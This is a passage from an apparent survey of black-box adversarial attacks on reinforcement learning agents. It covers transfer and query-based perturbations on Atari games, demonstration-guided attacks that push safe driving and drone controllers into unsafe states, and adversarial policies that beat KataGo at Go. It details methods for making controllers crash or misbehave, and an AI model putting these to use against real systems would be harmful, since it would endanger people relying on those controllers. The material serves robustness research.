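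For most combinations of game and algorithm, l1 perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much harm as those computed on the victim. This may be because an l1 perturbation can add something that looks like an object, such as a false ball in Pong, which may mislead any agent that plays the game.

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, compared attacks in the Atari game Breakout with and without the victim's weights. An attacker without them trained a substitute agent in the same environment. The table shows the victim's average score over ten runs:

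| Attack | DQN, weights known | DQN, substitute | PPO, weights known | PPO, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 356 | 427 | 427 |
| FGSM | 34 | 118 | 41 | 130 |
| Strategically timed | 58 | 68 | 44 | 69 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 98 | 66 | 100 |
| AAT | 7 | 28 | 7 | 20 |

He and colleagues' own attack, AAT, uses a transformer, a network that reads sequences, to produce each perturbation from earlier observations, actions and perturbations. The attacker first records attacks on the substitute and estimates the advantage A of each perturbation, which is how much more harm it does than is usual in that state. The transformer then learns to produce perturbations with a high advantage. A perturbation can have a large advantage on the substitute but not on the real victim, so AAT replaces A with A/(1 + λ|A|), which never exceeds 1/λ. He and colleagues credit this limit for part of the attack's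 strength against unfamiliar victims. In their comparison, PA-AD did less damage than FGSM when the weights were known. PA-AD's inventors found the reverse on other games, so the ranking may depend on budgets and tuning.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. In *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Sun attacked A3C agents using substitutes with a different architecture. Their Pong agent scored 20.62 without an attack. FGSM with a budget of 0.001 lowered the score to −20.70 using the victim's weights, but only to 20.58 using the substitute's. Five other attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner method, also left the score above 20 when they relied on the substitute. A victim that withstands transferred perturbations may therefore be as fragile as any other to an attacker who has its weights. In Breakout, however, transferred FGSM with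 a budget of 0.0005 removed two thirds of the score.

The first transfer attack in reinforcement learning targeted training. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) assumes an attacker who watches a DQN learn and trains a replica alongside it. At each step, the attacker uses the replica to perturb the next observation so that the attacker's chosen action appears to have the highest value. The victim then learns from this false value. The attacker needs to know the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the victim updates the slow copy of its network. Because the attacker must be present during training, the attack's success is weak evidence about the risk to an agent that has finished learning.

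### Copying the victim and estimating its gradient

An attacker who can submit observations and read the outputs can build a closer copy than one trained independently. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected observations together with the victim's Q-values and trained a surrogate to reproduce them. Its loss is the KL divergence between the two networks' action probabilities:

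Σ_a softmax(q_victim/τ)_a · log[softmax(q_victim/τ)_a / softmax(q_surrogate)_a]

The temperature τ controls how much the surrogate learns about the actions that the victim rejects. For the car near the right-hand line, with Q-values of 10, 1.9 and 0, τ = 1 gives steering left a probability of 0.9997, so the surrogate learns little beyond the victim's preferred action. With τ = 5, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, so the surrogate can also learn how the victim ranks the two wrong actions.

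The attacker then runs FGSM on the surrogate. In TORCS, a driving simulator, these perturbations did more harm than ones computed on independently trained agents, whether or not the surrogate had the victim's architecture. The perturbation budgets were large: 0.05 and 0.1, or about 13 and 26 grey levels.

The attacker can also skip the surrogate and measure the slopes directly. The finite-difference method raises one input coordinate by a small amount δ, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses L that result:

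slope of coordinate i ≈ [L(s + δ·e_i) − L(s − δ·e_i)] / 2δ

Here e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each coordinate takes two queries. Hopper has 11 inputs, so 22 queries give the whole gradient. A stack of four Atari frames has 28,224 inputs, so it takes 56,448 queries to get a gradient that is valid at one time step.

Xiao and colleagues cut the number by using the fact that steep slopes tend to lie close together in an image:

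1. Measure the slopes of some randomly chosen pixels.
2. Keep the pixels whose slope is at least θ.
3. Measure the slopes of their neighbours and again keep the steep ones.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds and treat every unmeasured slope as zero.

They prove that this finds more steep pixels per query than random sampling if the neighbours of steep pixels are steep more often than pixels in general. By the linear approximation, a pixel with a slope below θ adds less than εθ to the loss, so missing the shallow pixels weakens the attack only slightly. For a single 84 × 84 image, the full method takes 14,112 queries. Sampling took about 1,230 queries with ten rounds and 5,900 to 6,100 with a hundred, and it did similar damage on TORCS.

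Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that even a thousand queries per frame is too slow for an attack on a moving car, so they also tried computing one perturbation from early frames and adding it to all later ones.

Both methods need numerical outputs. If the attacker sees only the action a DQN chooses, the measured slope will almost always be zero. White-box attackers avoid this by applying a softmax to the Q-values, but here the attacker cannot see those values. A robot with continuous actions provides more information, because its torques or steering angles are numbers that change slightly with the input.

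### A few pixels on a few frames

An attacker who reads action probabilities can search for a harmful change without estimating a gradient at all. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, limited the search to a handful of pixels. Let o be the victim's normal action. The attacker looks for pixels and new pixel values that maximise

max_{j≠o} π(j|s+δ) − π(o|s+δ)

The search can stop once the network rates another action above the one it would normally choose. Qu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which starts with ten random candidates, each a list of pixel positions and changes in brightness, and scores them by querying the victim. It keeps the best fifth and fills the remaining places by recombining and randomly altering candidates. The search ends after at most 400 evaluations. Because this kind of search needs no gradients, it also suits inputs that change only in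 whole steps, such as stones on a Go board.

The attacker saves effort by choosing frames in which the victim is confident. The measure is the entropy of the action probabilities, divided by its maximum:

ζ = −Σ_a p(a)·log p(a) / log m

ζ is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when one is almost certain. In Pong, ζ is low when the ball is close to the paddle, where a wrong move loses a point.

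Changing one pixel more than halved the Breakout scores of agents trained with four algorithms, including DQN and PPO. The attack that altered the fewest frames changed a single pixel on about six of the 535 frames in an average episode and cut a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. The pixel could take any brightness, so the change may be visible, but its l1 size would be at most 4 even if it appeared in all four stacked frames, compared with the 28 that Huang and colleagues allowed at ε = 0.001.

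Causing a large loss for a PPO agent took 27 attacked frames at the same entropy threshold. The DQN agent's probabilities come from a softmax of Q-values, whose scale affects the entropy, so one threshold selects different numbers of frames for different algorithms. The difference in frame counts therefore does not show that the DQN agent is more fragile.

The search is faster if it starts from the pixel that worked on the previous attacked frame. In some cases, that pixel changed the agent's action without further search, which would let an attacker attack a game in real time.

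### Learning from the victim's rewards

Yu and Sun trained their attacker on the victim itself, as SA-RL does, so they didn't rely on transfer. Their attack, AdvRL-GAN, compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, perturbs the list and decodes it into a new frame. A second network learns to distinguish altered frames from real ones, which pushes the attacker to produce natural-looking images. The attacker trained for 800,000 steps with the same reward as in SA-RL.

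AdvRL-GAN cut the Pong agent's score from 20.62 to −12.07, whereas transferred perturbations had barely lowered it. In Breakout, the score fell from 346 to 38. AdvRL-GAN's advantage over transfer was smaller in Chopper Command, where the agent scored 3,260 without an attack, 1,767 under AdvRL-GAN and 1,890 under transferred Carlini–Wagner perturbations.

Training also uses a loss that steers the victim towards its least preferred action. An attacker who sees only the chosen action cannot identify the least preferred one, so AdvRL-GAN also needs the victim's ranking of its actions. When Yu and Sun removed this loss, the Pong agent scored about 20.5 again. Removing either of two other losses, which keep the perturbation small or natural, had the same effect, so the Pong result depends on combining all three.

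### Recorded episodes and delayed failures

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only watch the agent. The attacker had 500 recorded episodes and no access to the simulator, the algorithm or the network. They trained a sequence model to predict either the next action or the next ten from past observations and actions. It was right 82 to 97 per cent of the time on CartPole, Pong and Space Invaders.

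Although the model predicted accurately, FGSM and PGD perturbations computed on it lowered the victim's score no more than Gaussian noise of the same size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a successful attack pushes the victim into situations that the recordings do not contain, where the model predicts poorly. The recordings also rarely show the victim making bad moves, so the attacker cannot learn which would be most harmful. They conclude that every test of an attack should include random noise as a baseline.

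An attacker can also use the sequence model to target a later action. In what Zhao and colleagues call a time-bomb attack, the attacker perturbs one observation to change the action n steps later, and the victim sees clean observations in between. Their example is an attacker who wants a fuel truck to crash five seconds later, after the attacker has got clear.

They trained the model on a DQN agent and attacked agents trained with two other algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN). The budget was 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. Against Rainbow in Space Invaders, PGD changed the immediate action in 93 per cent of attempts and the action nine steps later in 82 per cent. Against Rainbow in Pong, it changed the immediate action in 62 per cent and later actions in only 6 to 28 per cent.

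The high figures may overstate how well the attacker controls the timing. Once the first action changes, the game takes a different course, and later actions may differ for that reason alone. If the later action were picked uniformly at random from six choices, it would differ from the original 83 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues give no success rate for random noise in this test and count any changed action as a success, even if it does no harm.

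### Attacking a safe controller with safe demonstrations

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also starts from recordings but uses them to learn what the victim avoids. The victims are agents trained by safe reinforcement learning to maximise their reward while keeping a second total, the safety cost, below a limit. The attacker tries to raise this cost, which might count the steps on which a car is speeding.

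From the victim, the attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of normal, safe driving or flying. They contain observations and actions, but nothing marks which states are dangerous. The attacker also has a matching simulator that gives the task reward. From these, the attacker trains three networks:

- **The dynamics model** f(o,a) predicts the next observation from the present observation o and the action a. It learns from the recordings alone.
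- **The constraint model** ĉ scores an observation. It learns to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for those that the attacker's own learning agent reaches in the simulator.
- **The surrogate policy** π_s is that learning agent. It pursues the task reward while avoiding observations that the constraint model scores above zero.

The last two train in alternation. The learning agent has the same reward as the safe driver but not the safety rule, so at first it goes where the safe driver never does. If going fast earns reward, for example, the agent will speed, and the constraint model will learn to give high speeds a high score. Other differences between the two drivers also raise the score, so the score is only a guess at what is unsafe. The process takes two rounds of 6,000 simulator steps.

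During the attack, the attacker reads the true observation o and looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

ĉ(f(o, π_s(o + δ)))

The surrogate receives the false observation and chooses an action. The dynamics model predicts the state that action leads to from the true observation, and the constraint model scores that predicted state. The formula keeps the true state fixed, as the corrected critic attack does. The attacker runs 25 steps of PGD through the three networks and sends the resulting false observation to the victim. The method works to the extent that the victim reacts to the false observation as the surrogate does.

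Fan and colleagues tested five simulated tasks, each at three budgets. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode at the largest budget. Episodes last up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in MetaDrive. Budgets are in each task's own sensor units, so they are not comparable between tasks.

| Task | What counts as unsafe | ε | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.20 | 1.1 | 124.8 |
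| CarRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.20 | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| DroneRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.20 | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.05 | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| MetaDrive | Driving faster than 10 km/h | 0.007 | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The attack did more harm than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. The exceptions were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smaller ones. In seven combinations, the attack also beat two attacks that used the victim's own critics. On DroneRun with ε = 0.10, it caused about 66 unsafe steps per episode, while uniform random noise caused about 129. When Fan and colleagues replaced the surrogate with the victim's own network and kept the same objective, the attack caused 267, so the constraint model was evidently useful there and the weakness was in the surrogate.

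The victim's reward did not reflect most of the harm these attacks caused. In MetaDrive, it stayed between 247 and 256 under attack, compared with 256.5 without an attack. On DroneRun, the reward under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the attack budget grew, while unsafe steps rose from 9 to 256.

The attacker also doesn't need recordings of the victim itself. Fan and colleagues repeated the attack with demonstrations from a different agent trained for the same task. Across 33 combinations of agents and budgets, the median damage was 1.03 times that done with the victim's own recordings. Withholding a controller's own data would therefore not help much if similar data are public. Adding noise or random behaviour to released recordings did not reliably protect the victim either. It usually weakened the attack on DroneCircle, but on DroneRun it made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as damaging at the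 two smaller budgets.

The new attack was also tested on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot's policy reads 130 numbers: 128 from a compressed camera image, plus measured speed and turning rate. When the attack could change each number by up to 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of the planned 300 steps. It never left the track in 20 runs without an attack or in five with random noise. Two versions of MAD that used the same surrogate drove it off in 10 of 25 runs, so the constraint and dynamics models made the attack considerably more effective. With the victim's own gradients, both the new attack and MAD succeeded in five out of five runs.

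### Aiming for a chosen behaviour

Attackers may want something other than a low reward. The owner of a shop on the delivery robot's detour might want the robot to pass the shop, even though sending it to the bridge would lower the reward more.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) presents an attack that does not need the victim's weights. The attacker trains a network to perturb the victim's observations so that the victim imitates demonstrations the attacker supplies. This imitation objective replaces SA-RL's reward of −r, so the attacker does not have to express the goal as a reward. Fan and colleagues point out that the victim still has to take part in the attacker's training.

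An attacker who controls the actuators can alter the victim's actions instead. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) trains an attacking policy to change those actions and lead the victim to a goal the attacker chooses. Victims that often used the largest actions available were harder to divert.

### What "black-box" leaves out

All these attacks do without the weights, but the other things they need vary widely:

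| Attack | Needed from the victim | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer (Huang and colleagues) | Architecture, and in one setting the algorithm and its settings | Training environment with rewards |
| Imitation (Xiao and colleagues) | Q-values for many observations | Realistic observations to submit |
| Finite differences (Xiao and colleagues) | Numerical outputs, thousands of times per image | Nothing |
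| Few-pixel search (Qu and colleagues) | Action probabilities, up to 400 times per attacked frame | Nothing |
| AdvRL-GAN (Yu and Sun) | Chosen and least preferred actions throughout training | Environment with rewards |
| Sequence model (Zhao and colleagues) | 500 recorded episodes | Nothing |
| Demonstration-guided (Fan and colleagues) | 20 safe episodes, from the victim or a similar agent | Matching environment with rewards |

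Researchers use different labels for attacks made without the weights. Huang and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker knows the algorithm and architecture but not the weights. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), which tests robot policies that learned by copying demonstrations, calls the same level of access grey-box.

Anyone can download Atari games for free, so an attacker can easily get access to the environment. An attacker who targets a factory robot or a power grid would have to build a simulator, and errors in it would carry over to the surrogate. Fan and colleagues leave the effect of such errors to future work. Access to rewards seems a smaller obstacle, because an attacker who wants a car to crash can write a reward for crashing without knowing what the car's designers rewarded.

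The attacks also assume that the attacker can read the victim's true observation and replace it before the victim acts. On Fan and colleagues' robot, the attacker changed the 130 numbers after the robot's software had compressed the camera image. They describe this as a compromised perception system and did not try to fool the camera. An attacker with that much control might also be able to copy the policy's weights, and would then not need a surrogate.

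*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines attacks on teams of agents by an attacker who can alter the input but has too little information to train a surrogate, for example because they see observations but not actions. It reports that effective attacks are still possible.

An attacker who shares the victim's environment can attack without tampering with the victim's inputs. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains another agent whose ordinary, permitted behaviour leads the victim into mistakes. The attacker learns a reward for this agent by interacting with the victim, and needs neither access to the victim's network nor control of its observations or actions. Because the victim always sees the true state, limiting false observations does not protect it.

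## What happens when the agent plans ahead with its value and policy networks?

Most of the victims described so far choose each action with a single pass through a network. An AlphaZero-like agent instead uses its policy-value network to simulate moves and replies and estimate where they lead before choosing. This search can correct a bad first estimate, because a losing move often turns out badly within a few simulated moves. But the policy output determines which moves the search tries, and the value output determines how it scores them, so the search can fail to correct a large enough error in either.

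Most of the evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The only reward comes at the end, so a position's value can be written as the probability of winning.

### How the network guides the search

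Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations, usually adding one position per pass. Researchers call each pass a simulation or a visit:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it.
2. The network evaluates the new position. Its policy output gives every legal move a prior probability P, and its value output gives the chance of winning.
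3. The search adds the position to the tree and includes the new value in the average Q of every move on the path.

On the way down, the search picks the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s) is the number of earlier passes through position s, N(s,a) is the number of those that took move a, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have scored well, while the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits. After the last pass, the agent typically plays the move with the most visits.

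Suppose a player has two moves, A and B. A leads to positions that the network values at 0.4, while B wins and leads to positions valued at 0.95. Let c = 1 and let an untried move start with Q = 0. If B has a prior of 0.1, the search tries B after about 30 simulations and soon prefers it. If B has a prior of 0.001, this takes about 160,000 simulations, so an agent that runs 50 simulations per move would never try it. Programs differ in the value they give untried moves, which changes these numbers, but a tiny prior always delays the discovery of a winning move.

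A wrong value causes a different failure. If the value network gives 0.95 to lost positions, the search examines the losing move and still selects it. More simulations help only if they go deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

### Adding stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for small changes to a Go position that make a strong program blunder. They added one or two stones that don't affect who is winning, because every change to a Go board is visible and a limit on pixel differences would be no use. In one of their examples, Black can kill a group of white stones. After they add two irrelevant stones, KataGo, running 50 simulations, saves four black stones instead and gives up much more territory. The added stones had made the killing move's prior too small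 for the search to find it.

To check that a changed position s′ is equivalent to the original s, Lan and colleagues used a stronger program as an examiner: KataGo's 40-block network with 800 simulations. Write V for the examiner's estimate of the winning chance and v for the victim's. The two positions count as equivalent if the same player is to move and

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

A one-stone attack adds a stone and a pass, so the same player is still to move. A two-stone attack adds one black and one white stone. Each stone by itself must change the winning chance no more than a pass would. All added stones must lie in areas that already clearly belong to one player, where amateurs can easily see that another stone is a wasted move.

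The examiner might also blunder in the changed position, especially if it uses the same network as the victim. Lan and colleagues therefore had it evaluate the best move from the original position as well.

They defined two kinds of success, with a threshold t for the size of the error:

- **Value attack:** the victim's estimate is within 0.15 of the examiner's in the original position, but off by at least t in the changed one.
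- **Policy attack:** the victim's preferred move is sound in the original position, but in the changed one its new choice lowers the winning chance by at least t, according to the examiner. The original move must still be good in the changed position, and the new move must also be bad in the original.

With t = 0.5, a successful policy attack turns a certain win into an even game or worse. A successful value attack may not change the agent's move. If the agent chooses moves directly from its policy output, it doesn't use the false value, just as a PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions.

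### Searching without gradients

Gradients are little help here because an attacker can only add whole stones. Lan and colleagues instead tried candidate stones directly. Each game offered about 600,000 changed positions on average, and evaluating each one with the examiner takes 800 simulations, so they used two shortcuts.

The search runs backwards from the end of the game. If a stone would matter late in the game, it would probably have mattered earlier too, when the area around it was less settled. Lan and colleagues prove this under assumptions that they say hold for most Go positions, including that the move played was the best one. Once the program finds that a stone matters, it can therefore skip that stone at all earlier positions.

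The other shortcut uses the triangle inequality. For any successful value attack,

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s) − V(s′)| ≥ t − 0.1

To check the left-hand side, the program needs only the victim's estimate for the changed position and the examiner's estimate for the original, which it already has. Suppose the examiner gives the original position a winning chance of 0.8 and t = 0.5. The program can then discard every candidate for which the victim's estimate is above 0.4, without running the examiner. This test removed more than 99 per cent of candidates, and the whole method was usually over 100 times faster than checking everything.

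### Is the policy harder to attack than the value?

Lan and colleagues attacked four programs on 99 recorded games, some between programs, some between professionals and some between the two. The table gives the percentage of games in which a one- or two-stone attack succeeded against the network alone, without search:

| Program | Value, t = 0.5 | Policy, t = 0.5 | Value, t = 0.7 | Policy, t = 0.7 |
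|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100 | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| Leela Zero | 98 | 97 | 84 | 93 |
| ELF OpenGo | 100 | 97 | 87 | 88 |
| CGI | 100 | 96 | 100 | 89 |

A game counts as a success if the attack works on at least one position in it, so these percentages measure how often a game contains a weakness. A randomly chosen pair of meaningless stones would rarely do any harm. For KataGo's policy at t = 0.5, the program ran the victim on about 128,000 positions per game.

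Lan and colleagues say that the policy is generally harder to attack than the value. This is true of KataGo and CGI at both thresholds. For Leela Zero and ELF, the difference at t = 0.5 is only one to three points, or about one to three games, and at t = 0.7 the policy attack succeeded more often. With only one added stone, the policy attack did better against Leela Zero and ELF at both thresholds. The success criterion for a policy attack is also stricter, since the attack has to meet extra conditions and can only start from positions that the player is not already losing.

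They then let KataGo search, and attacked it on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. These are the success rates at t = 0.5, in per cent:

| Simulations | Value, one stone | Value, up to two | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| 5 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 100 |
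| 50 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 68 |

Running a few simulations did not protect the agent's choice of move. With 50 simulations, two-stone attacks still changed the move in 13 games and the value in 11. This difference is too small to show that either output is more vulnerable, and one-stone attacks changed the value more often than the move.

Three amateur players checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases, and agreed about the rest after longer thought and discussion. They recognised every wrong move as a mistake when the victim had played without search, but only 70 per cent when it had searched. The search had removed the most obvious blunders, so the remaining errors were harder for people to see, and the evidence for them depends more on the examiner.

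Many policy attacks worked because the network relies too much on the most recent moves. A Go network typically receives several previous board positions as well as the current one, so an added stone looks like a move a player has just made. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over two versions of the move order. On the 19 games, this cut the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84 to 58 per cent and that of two-stone attacks from 100 to 89 per cent.

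They found similar weaknesses in NoGo, a game in which capturing is illegal. In 10 of 20 games on a 9 × 9 board, the network made a mistake that a much weaker program could identify, although the network had beaten that program in all 1,000 games they played.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that the move history in these examples is unrealistic. In that history, the network's last move is a poor one that it might never choose. An attacker who could force a player to make a particular move would also have easier ways to win, such as making the player resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a real game into the positions they found. Their results show that the network makes errors, but not that an opponent can exploit them.

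### Winning by legal moves

To attack KataGo, Wang and colleagues trained opponents that only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo's input is the true board, so there is no perturbation budget. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights.

The adversary's training method resembles AlphaZero's, except that the adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary has to predict KataGo's replies. In the main version, it draws each reply from KataGo's policy output, which takes little compute but leaves out KataGo's own search. The adversary starts with random weights and would lose every game to the full program, so it first plays early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as it improves.

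The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by securing one corner and scattering stones through the rest of the board. KataGo passed when it was far ahead by ordinary standards, and the adversary then ended the game by passing too.

The result depended on the scoring rules. Human players normally agree to remove "dead" stones, which cannot escape capture, before they count, but the Tromp–Taylor rules for computer Go count every stone still on the board. KataGo therefore lost the territory around the adversary's scattered stones, while the adversary kept its corner. Lan and colleagues objected that players do not normally decide a game this way and that KataGo would win under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules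 and that they had configured it to use them. Both points are correct. KataGo lost under the rules it was playing by, but the games do not show that it misjudged the fight on the board.

Wang and colleagues then removed the disputed weakness by barring KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a new adversary against it that wins by capturing stones, so the scoring dispute does not affect its results.

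### The cyclic attack

The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, and then captures the ring. These are its win rates:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search, passing restricted | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, passing restricted | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

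Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary uses 600 visits and loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

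For most of a typical game, KataGo wrongly estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. This helps to explain why extra search helps so little. If the network gives almost the same high value to a position where the ring is safe and one where it is doomed, these values give the search little basis for choosing a move that saves the ring. The search detects the danger only when a simulated line of play comes close to the capture, and by then it may be too late to avoid it. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wang and colleagues list positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

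Selection partly explains why search helps less against the cyclic attack than against the meaningless-stone attack. Lan and colleagues counted an example only if KataGo judged it correctly with 800 simulations and a hint, so more search was likely to help. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary against versions of KataGo using up to 131,072 visits, which favoured errors that search does not correct.

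Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF. Those rates are low, but the adversary's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. People adapt better than the adversary does. An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

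### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. The original adversary later lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

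Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. The table shows the adversaries that did best at high visit counts:

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
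| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row has a different adversary, and the adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the victims by robustness. For example, the adversary that won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network had more training than the one that won 47 per cent against the May network, so the higher figure does not mean that KataGo had become weaker.

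The December 2023 network also lost to an attack without a ring. This adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but it did less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more.

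For the third row, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against the current victim and training the victim against that adversary. Each new victim usually lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had already met. The attacks in all nine rounds used rings that differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not reliably transfer what they had learned from one to the next.

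A fresh adversary, trained without seeing the intermediate victims, beat the final victim in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. Its training took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the victim. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4 per cent of games, whereas the original adversary had won 97 per cent against the original KataGo. The retraining had therefore made search much more effective against this adversary, though the last adversary of the nine rounds still won often at high visit counts.

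KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train one that, by their estimate, matches top human players at 32,768 visits, but a cyclic attack still beat it. The convolutional design therefore cannot be the whole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which an agent meets only opponents with the same flaws, but they did not test a different training method.

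### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

By July 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million games to KataGo's public training run, and KataGo had added strong new networks in March and April. That summer it also released transformer-based networks, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* by AI Sensei, a company that offers game analysis. These networks are all newer than the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked, so the earlier win rates may not apply to them. The transformer experiment gives no reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will remove the weakness.

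David Wu, who created KataGo, calls the problem "still unsolved" in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026. He says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because the developers added more examples by hand. The interview may have taken place well before publication, since the interviewer dates the research on cyclic attacks to "a year or two ago".

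Wu's explanation concerns eyes, the empty points inside a group that keep it alive. A group with two real eyes cannot be captured. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, a group can survive with two eyes that are false by this rule. People can be misled at first but usually learn the exception from a few examples. Wu thinks that the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and needs many examples of each variation. Rings can differ in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how they interact with other groups, so he expects the network to keep getting some combinations wrong.

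### An opponent that reads the victim's network

The adversaries in Go use KataGo's policy output to predict its replies. An attacker with the victim's weights can see more of the network than this output. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that observe parts of the victim's network during play. The victims were 20 PPO agents that act without search. They played Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each agent controls a team of eleven.

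At every time step, the attacker runs a copy of the victim's network on the current state and adds some of the results to the opponent's own input. Casper and colleagues compared four versions:

- a black-box opponent that sees only the game;
- one that also sees the victim's action probabilities and value estimate;
- one that sees the activations of the last layer before those outputs;
- one that sees all of these.

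The action probabilities show what the victim is likely to do next. The value estimate helps the opponent train its own critic, because in a game where one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, the opponent's value is about the negative of the victim's.

All three white-box opponents did better than the black-box one after 50 million training steps. The two that saw the activations did best, matching the black-box opponent's final performance after only 5 million steps. The action probabilities and value estimate helped less without the activations. Casper and colleagues always supplied those two together, so the experiment does not show how much the value estimate contributed.

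An attacker needs the victim's weights for this, including its critic's if the opponent is to see the value estimate, and the same view of the game as the victim at the same moment. Casper and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more useful to developers who want to find flaws before release than to attackers. White-box adversaries found flaws faster, but when the researchers trained a simulated running robot against them, it became no more robust than with black-box ones.

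## Which agents are most fragile, and why?

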